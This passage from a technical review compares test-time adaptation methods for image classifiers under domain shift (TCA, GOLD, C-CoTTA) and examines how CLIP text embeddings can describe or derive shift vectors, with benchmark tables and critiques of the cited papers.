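*Maintaining Consistent Inter-Class Topology in Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which shares some authors with the C-CoTTA paper, introduced TCA, a method that uses distances between class centres instead of directions. For each pair of centres a distance d apart, TCA calculates exp(−2d²), and its loss is the logarithm of the average of these values. The value for a pair is 1 if the centres coincide, 0.14 at a distance of 1 and 0.0003 at a distance of 2, so the loss mostly pushes apart classes that are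 close together. If the gulls' centre moved onto the cockatoos' current centre, the pair would get the highest possible value, whereas C-CoTTA's class loss can miss such a collision. TCA's loss spreads the classes out without using any source distances, although the paper describes the method as preserving the relations between classes that the model learned in the source domain.

TCA still depends on predicted labels, and it can fail when batches are small. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 14.7% with batches of 200 images and 15.2% with batches of 50, but 61.5% with one image at a time. A network that does not adapt had an error of 43.5%.

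GOLD, which Lai and colleagues published in March 2026, changes the features only within a small subspace that affects the class scores. Movements at right angles to the classifier's weight vectors don't change the scores, so they need no correction. In the two-bird example, reversing the noise moves the features by (1, −2), which raises the cockatoo's lead by 3. The shortest movement that raises the lead by the same amount is (1.5, −1.5), along the difference between the weight vectors.

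GOLD begins with the main directions of the classifier's weights and updates them using gradients from confidently classified images. It keeps 64 directions and learns how much to stretch or shrink the features along each one. It otherwise trains only a small set of normalisation parameters. Freezing the rest of the feature extractor limits how outdated the source prototypes can become. GOLD adjusts the features in the directions that matter for the classifier's decision, unlike C-CoTTA, which trains the model to ignore the direction in which the data moved.

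All three papers report results with and without their additions. The table gives the error in percent before and after adding them:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-CoTTA (2024) | 15.66 → 14.71 | 31.19 → 29.92 | 60.56 → 59.43 |
| TCA (2025) | 16.05 → 14.70 | 32.11 → 29.72 | 63.14 → 59.31 |
| GOLD (2026) | 16.24 → 14.12 | 29.87 → 28.56 | 62.45 → 59.32 |

GOLD has the lowest error on both CIFAR sets, but on ImageNet-C the three methods' errors are within 0.12 points of each other. The starting errors differ by up to 2.6 points, so a larger reduction doesn't mean a method's additions are better. The main results for TCA and GOLD are averages of five runs, reported without a spread. Neither paper includes C-CoTTA in its comparison.

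TCA's authors do report a spread on CCC, a much longer benchmark in which one corruption gradually turns into the next. They compared TCA with RDumb, a simple method that resets the model to its original weights at regular intervals. The table shows accuracy in percent, so higher is better:

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 14.9 ± 0.88 | 7.7 ± 0.43 | 1.1 ± 0.16 |
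| RDumb | 49.3 ± 0.88 | 38.9 ± 1.40 | 9.6 ± 1.60 |
| TCA | 49.1 ± 0.35 | 39.5 ± 0.53 | 10.1 ± 0.22 |

The differences between TCA and RDumb are smaller than RDumb's spread at every level of difficulty. CoTTA is less than two points behind TCA on CIFAR-10-C but fails almost completely here, so good results on the short benchmarks do not guarantee stability over a long run. The 2024 paper did not test C-CoTTA on CCC, and its only evidence for long-term stability is the ten cycles of repeated images.

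## Can a shift vector be put into words, or derived from them?

A shift vector is a list of numbers that gives the direction and distance the features moved. The people running a model cannot tell from these numbers alone whether the images have become noisier, darker or more like drawings. A description in words would help them choose a remedy, such as cleaning a lens or collecting photographs taken at night. If words can describe a shift vector, it may also be possible to compute one from a description of a domain before any of its images arrive.

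### Reading a vector from images and known concepts

One way to interpret a shift vector v is to sort images by the dot product of their features with v and look at both ends of the list, as Kim and colleagues did with CAVs. If the images at the top are all grainy, v probably relates to grain.

Sorting only the source images by their dot product with the shift vector can help show whether a change in class proportions has contaminated the vector. In the fourth section's two-class example, such a change turned the vector from (0, 1) to (−1.2, 1). The source prototypes, (0, 0) and (4, 0), both have a dot product of 0 with the original vector, but their dot products with the contaminated vector are 0 and −4.8, so sorting by the contaminated vector would largely separate the two classes.

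The other way is to compare v with the directions of known concepts. If c is a CAV of length 1, then v · c is the average change in the images' scores for that concept. The result is ambiguous when the concepts' directions overlap. Suppose the direction for "grainy" is (0, 1) and the direction for "bright" is (0.6, 0.8). A shift of (0, 2) raises the "grainy" score by 2 and the "bright" score by 1.6, even if the images are no brighter.

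This comparison covers only concepts that someone thought to test, and each CAV needs its own example images. A network that represents text and images in the same space makes it much easier to test many concepts, because a phrase can replace the example images.

### A space shared by images and text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known network of this kind. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors, called embeddings, with the same number of dimensions. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with captions. As *Cross the Gap* (2025) explains, each training step takes a batch of N pairs, raises the cosine similarity of the N correct pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. For an image embedding Iₙ and its caption's embedding Tₙ, the loss is

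−ln [ exp(cos(Iₙ, Tₙ)/τ) / Σₘ exp(cos(Iₙ, Tₘ)/τ) ]

where τ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss reacts to small differences. A second term does the same for each caption, comparing it with all the images. After training, CLIP can classify an image without further examples by choosing the class whose description, such as "a photo of a cockatoo", has the most similar embedding.

Images and texts still occupy separate regions of the space, which researchers call the modality gap. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) found an average cosine of about 0.3 within each kind of embedding, but about 0 between images and texts. *Hide and Seek* (2026) models an embedding as a centre for its modality plus an offset for the concept:

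image of a dog = μ_image + V_dog
text about a dog = μ_text + V_dog

Subtracting one text embedding from another cancels μ_text, just as subtracting one image embedding from another cancels μ_image. If this model is right, the gap does not affect differences, so a shift vector computed from text should match one computed from images.

Features from a network trained without text can be described in words by mapping them into CLIP's embedding space. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues trained a linear layer that predicts an image's CLIP embedding from another network's features. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) does the same with a map of the form W g(x) + b, where g(x) is the other network's feature vector. A shift vector v in the original network becomes Wv in CLIP's space, because the constant b cancels when one mapped feature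 vector is subtracted from another.

Moayeri and colleagues used their map to compare ImageNet with ObjectNet, a collection of photographs taken in people's homes. With a ResNet-50, the ObjectNet images were significantly more similar to the text "indoors" than the ImageNet images were. This result is sensible, but they already knew to test for that difference. Someone without that knowledge might have to search through hundreds of phrases, and some would differ significantly by chance. The map was also learned from ImageNet photographs, so it may be less accurate for images unlike them.

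### Directions of failure

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) introduced an early method for captioning a direction. They ran a trained classifier on labelled validation images and recorded its errors. For each class, they then trained a linear support vector machine on the images' CLIP embeddings to separate the misclassified images from the correctly classified ones. The normal to the support vector machine's decision boundary is the direction of failure for that class.

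To caption the direction, they start with a general description r, such as "a photo of a person", and a list of more specific ones, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". For each specific description c, they compute

(c − r) / ‖c − r‖

and choose the description for which this vector points most strongly towards the errors. Subtracting r leaves only what the extra words add.

They tested the method on problems they had planted. In one test, a network learned to tell old faces from young ones using photographs in which most of the old people were men and most of the young were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images the method flagged as likely errors. In another test, they took 20 broad classes of five subclasses each and removed most of the training images of one subclass per class, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The method ranked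 the right subclass first in 80% of the classes and in the top two in 95%, compared with 20% and 40% for random guessing.

A direction of failure separates inputs the model gets wrong from those it gets right, rather than target data from source data. Finding it therefore requires correct class labels, and it can exist within a single domain. If new photographs are both snowier and darker but only the darkness causes errors, the shift vector contains both changes, while the direction of failure should mainly reflect the darkness. Because the direction of failure is a filter vector, correlated features can tilt it away from the average difference between errors and successes.

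Jain and colleagues computed their direction in CLIP's space because the tested network may have memorised its rare training images, which would make its features for those images unreliable. Because the direction is in CLIP's space, it describes the images the network gets wrong, but it can't be subtracted from the network's own features or used directly to measure the network's sensitivity.

### From words to a vector

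Image-editing methods have used differences between CLIP text embeddings since 2021. For example, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) subtracts the current caption's embedding from a new caption's embedding and rotates the image's embedding towards the difference. An image generator then produces the edited image from the rotated embedding.

In *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to distribution shift, first by going from images to words. For each class, they subtracted the mean CLIP embedding of its photographs from that of its sketches to get a class-level shift vector. A program then searched for the caption whose embedding was most similar to this vector. Over all classes, the most frequent words were about style, such as "sketch", or about the background, such as "white". For clip art, they included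 "cartoon" and "illustration". The captions had high similarity scores, but the search maximised those scores, so the sensible words are better evidence than the scores.

Their method, LanCE (Language-guided Concept-Erasing), goes from words to a vector. It improves concept bottleneck models, which classify images from concept scores. Here those scores are the similarities between the image's CLIP embedding and the embeddings of phrases such as "round shape". The method trains only the weights W of the final layer, using labelled photographs:

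1. Embed "a photo of an apple" and "a sketch of an apple" as text, and subtract the first from the second. The result, Δt, is a shift vector made from words.
2. Take the dot product of Δt with the embedding of each concept. This gives the expected change in every concept score, a list called a.
3. Multiply by the final layer's weights. Wa is the expected change in the class scores.
4. Repeat this for every class and for 200 kinds of image suggested by the language model GPT-3.5, and add the average absolute value of Wa to the classification loss.

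The added term pushes W towards being orthogonal to the changes in concept scores. Everything after the CLIP embedding is linear, so Wa also measures how fast the class scores change as the embedding moves along Δt. LanCE therefore penalises almost the same quantity as C-CoTTA's domain loss, but it gets the vector from text and needs no target images.

Suppose that going from photograph to sketch changes the score for "red" by −0.5 and the score for "round" by 0.1. If the apple class has weights of 2 and 1 for these concepts, its score falls by 0.9. With weights of 0.2 and 1, the two changes cancel and the penalty is zero. The model still uses "red" in that case, so "erasing" overstates what the method does.

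It can't remove every sensitivity either. With 50 classes, the 200 descriptions produce 10,000 vectors in a 768-dimensional space. If these vectors span the whole space, the only classifier orthogonal to all of them is one whose output doesn't depend on the image, so training can only reach a compromise.

Zeng and colleagues trained three kinds of bottleneck model on photographs and tested them on other kinds of image. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after adding the penalty:

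| Model and source of its concepts | Bird paintings | Animal clip art | Animal sculptures | 3D models of vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-CBM, people | 50.5 → 55.5 | 81.9 → 83.7 | 70.4 → 75.8 | 60.6 → 63.5 |
| PCBM, the database ConceptNet | 54.4 → 57.5 | 84.8 → 86.6 | 76.7 → 79.7 | 65.9 → 68.3 |
| LaBo, a language model | 56.2 → 59.6 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 74.6 → 80.0 | 63.2 → 68.0 |
| CLIP without further training | 52.8 | 90.3 | 82.1 | 66.3 |

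Accuracy rose in all 12 cases, by 3.5 percentage points on average, without falling on photographs. With a smaller version of CLIP, it rose in 11 of the 12. However, CLIP without further training did better than every corrected model on clip art and sculptures, so on those images the penalty recovered only part of the accuracy lost by training on photographs.

They also used PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, three collections that each contain several styles. On DomainNet, LaBo trained on photographs improved from 54.7% to 57.1% on average across the five other styles. The paper prints averages of 55.6% and 56.2%, which don't match its results for the individual styles.

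The models had not been trained on images from the test domains, but GPT-3.5's list of descriptions already included terms for them, such as "painting", "clipart", "sculpture" and "3D model". When Zeng and colleagues removed the descriptions related to each test domain, LaBo kept only 38–58% of its gain in the table. Even this may overstate how well the method handles an unanticipated domain, because removing descriptions with the words "sculpture", "statue" and "3D" leaves "stone carving" on the list. Zeng and colleagues did not try random vectors of the same length, which would show how much of the remaining gain comes from restricting the weights, whatever the direction.

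Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues (2022) had earlier used the difference between text embeddings to create training data, in *Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains*. Their method, LADS, trains a small network to move the CLIP embeddings of photographs in the direction from "a photo of a puffin" to "a painting of a puffin". A classifier then learns from both the original and the moved embeddings. On bird paintings, this classifier reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for the best comparable classifier.

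LADS needs a second loss that keeps each moved embedding recognisable as its class. Dunlap and colleagues point out that this loss would be unnecessary if a single direction described the whole shift. In practice, training on the direction alone removed class information and made the embeddings of different images too similar.

*Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari and Guo, 2025) uses a description of the target domain without subtracting a description of the source. Its method, STAR, embeds a name such as "Art Painting" and shifts each batch of source features so that its mean equals the text embedding. STAR then finds the main directions of the shifted features, projects the original features onto them and trains the classifier mostly on the projected features. The shift runs from a mean of image features to a text embedding, so it can include the modality gap as well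 as the change of domain.

After training on PACS photographs, STAR averaged 60.3% accuracy on the other three styles, against 57.1% for the best competing method. But STAR also trains the network to imitate CLIP's image features, and without that step its average fell to 55.8%. Heidari and Guo compared several text encoders but did not try a wrong description, so it is unclear how much the words contributed.

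### Describing a shift with several concepts

A single vector merges changes that affect different images. In *Conceptualizing Concept Drift*, Roberts, Hinder and colleagues instead describe a change with a histogram of concepts. They use "concept drift" to mean any change in the data over time.

The method trains a classifier to predict whether an image came before or after the change. It then breaks each period's image-patch features into ten recurring components, which serve as concepts, and finds the concept that matters most to the classifier's prediction for each image. The histogram shows how often each concept mattered most in each period.

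In one example, red wolves and Arctic foxes appeared only before the change, and white wolves and grey foxes only after it. The histogram separated the two groups and also identified two animals that were present throughout. Over 50 random versions of this task, the classifier was right 79% of the time, and a simple rule using only the top concept was right 77% of the time, so the histogram retained most of what the classifier had learned. However, the concepts appear as image patches, so a person still has to name them. The tests also involved whole classes of animals appearing and disappearing, which is easier to see in a patch than a slight change of contrast.

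Differences between scanners are harder to name. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) studied them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites features as a longer list in which most entries are zero for any given image. Individual entries are often easier to interpret than the original features. Their autoencoder turned 768 features of prostate tissue into 3,840.

They had 8,141 tissue samples in matching images from two scanners. A linear classifier learned to identify the scanner, and they set the features with the largest weights for the second scanner to zero. They then trained another classifier, on images from the first scanner only, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The table shows its AUC:

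| Features | The two scanners | Four unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| Sparse | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| Sparse, 256 removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| Sparse, 3,500 removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

For the two scanners, most of the small improvement came from the sparse autoencoder rather than from removing features. Performance on the unseen conditions improved only after 91% of the features were removed, and even then the AUC for thinly cut tissue fell from 0.605 to 0.586. Removing so many features may help by simplifying the classifier as well as by removing information about the scanner.

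The features are also hard to describe simply. Those that best identified the scanner often responded to the same tissue in both scanners' images, and some responded to the background. They seem to reflect how strongly each scanner shows ordinary structures, and there may be no convenient phrase for that. Dunlap and colleagues likewise warn that LADS may not apply to natural shifts that nobody can put into words.

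### Do text and image differences agree?

Every vector derived from text depends on an assumption. If Δd is the shift vector computed from images and Δt the one computed from text, the two should be parallel:

Δt = s Δd, for some positive number s

CLIP's training supports only a weaker claim. Let I₁ and T₁ be the embeddings of a photograph and its description, and I₂ and T₂ those of a sketch and its description. If CLIP matches both images to the right descriptions, then I₁ · T₁ is greater than I₁ · T₂, and I₂ · T₂ is greater than I₂ · T₁. Therefore

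(I₂ − I₁) · (T₂ − T₁) = (I₂ · T₂ − I₂ · T₁) + (I₁ · T₁ − I₁ · T₂) > 0

The angle between the two differences must be less than 90 degrees, but it could be 89. This fits Dunlap and colleagues' advice not to use LADS if CLIP is very poor at recognising the domains or classes.

Even a moderate angle between Δt and Δd matters, because a model that becomes completely insensitive to Δt can still respond to the part of Δd perpendicular to Δt. That part is 44% as long as Δd when the cosine between the two vectors is 0.9, and 87% as long when the cosine is 0.5.

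*DeltaSpace* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that differences between CLIP's image embeddings agree with differences between its text embeddings. In two-dimensional plots of faces and everyday scenes, the image and text embeddings formed separate groups, but the differences between pairs of images mixed with the differences between their captions. Lyu and colleagues also trained an image editor on image differences alone and successfully controlled it with text differences. These results show that image and text differences are related, but do not establish that they match exactly, because such plots distort angles and an editor can work without exact agreement.

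Sam, Willmott and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences*, found much weaker agreement. They subtracted one image embedding from another and used the embedding of a phrase to decide, for example, which image showed the larger animal. CLIP was right 52–55% of the time on four datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Training it on descriptions of differences raised this to 59–68%. This is not a direct test of Δt, because they embedded a single phrase about the difference instead of subtracting the embedding of one description from that of another.

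The closest measurement for CLIP-like networks concerns objects. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings. For each of 65 kinds of object, they found the feature in each autoencoder that best identified the object and compared the two directions. The average cosine was 0.49, an angle of about 61 degrees. Some of this angle comes from errors in estimating the directions, but pairs from two autoencoders trained on the same kind of data were closer together. The result contradicts the simple model in which each concept has the same offset in images and texts.

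For image quality, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence from a different kind of network that generates both text and images. Directions for motion blur and low resolution computed from one kind of data also worked when applied to the other. As with Lyu and colleagues' editor, the text and image directions must overlap for this to work, but they need not be parallel.

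No published study seems to report the cosine between Δt and Δd for domain shifts in CLIP, although collections such as DomainNet already contain the data needed to compute it. Comparing vectors from two halves of the images would show how much of the angle between Δt and Δd is due to sampling noise, and using descriptions of unrelated domains would show how high the cosine can be when the description is wrong.
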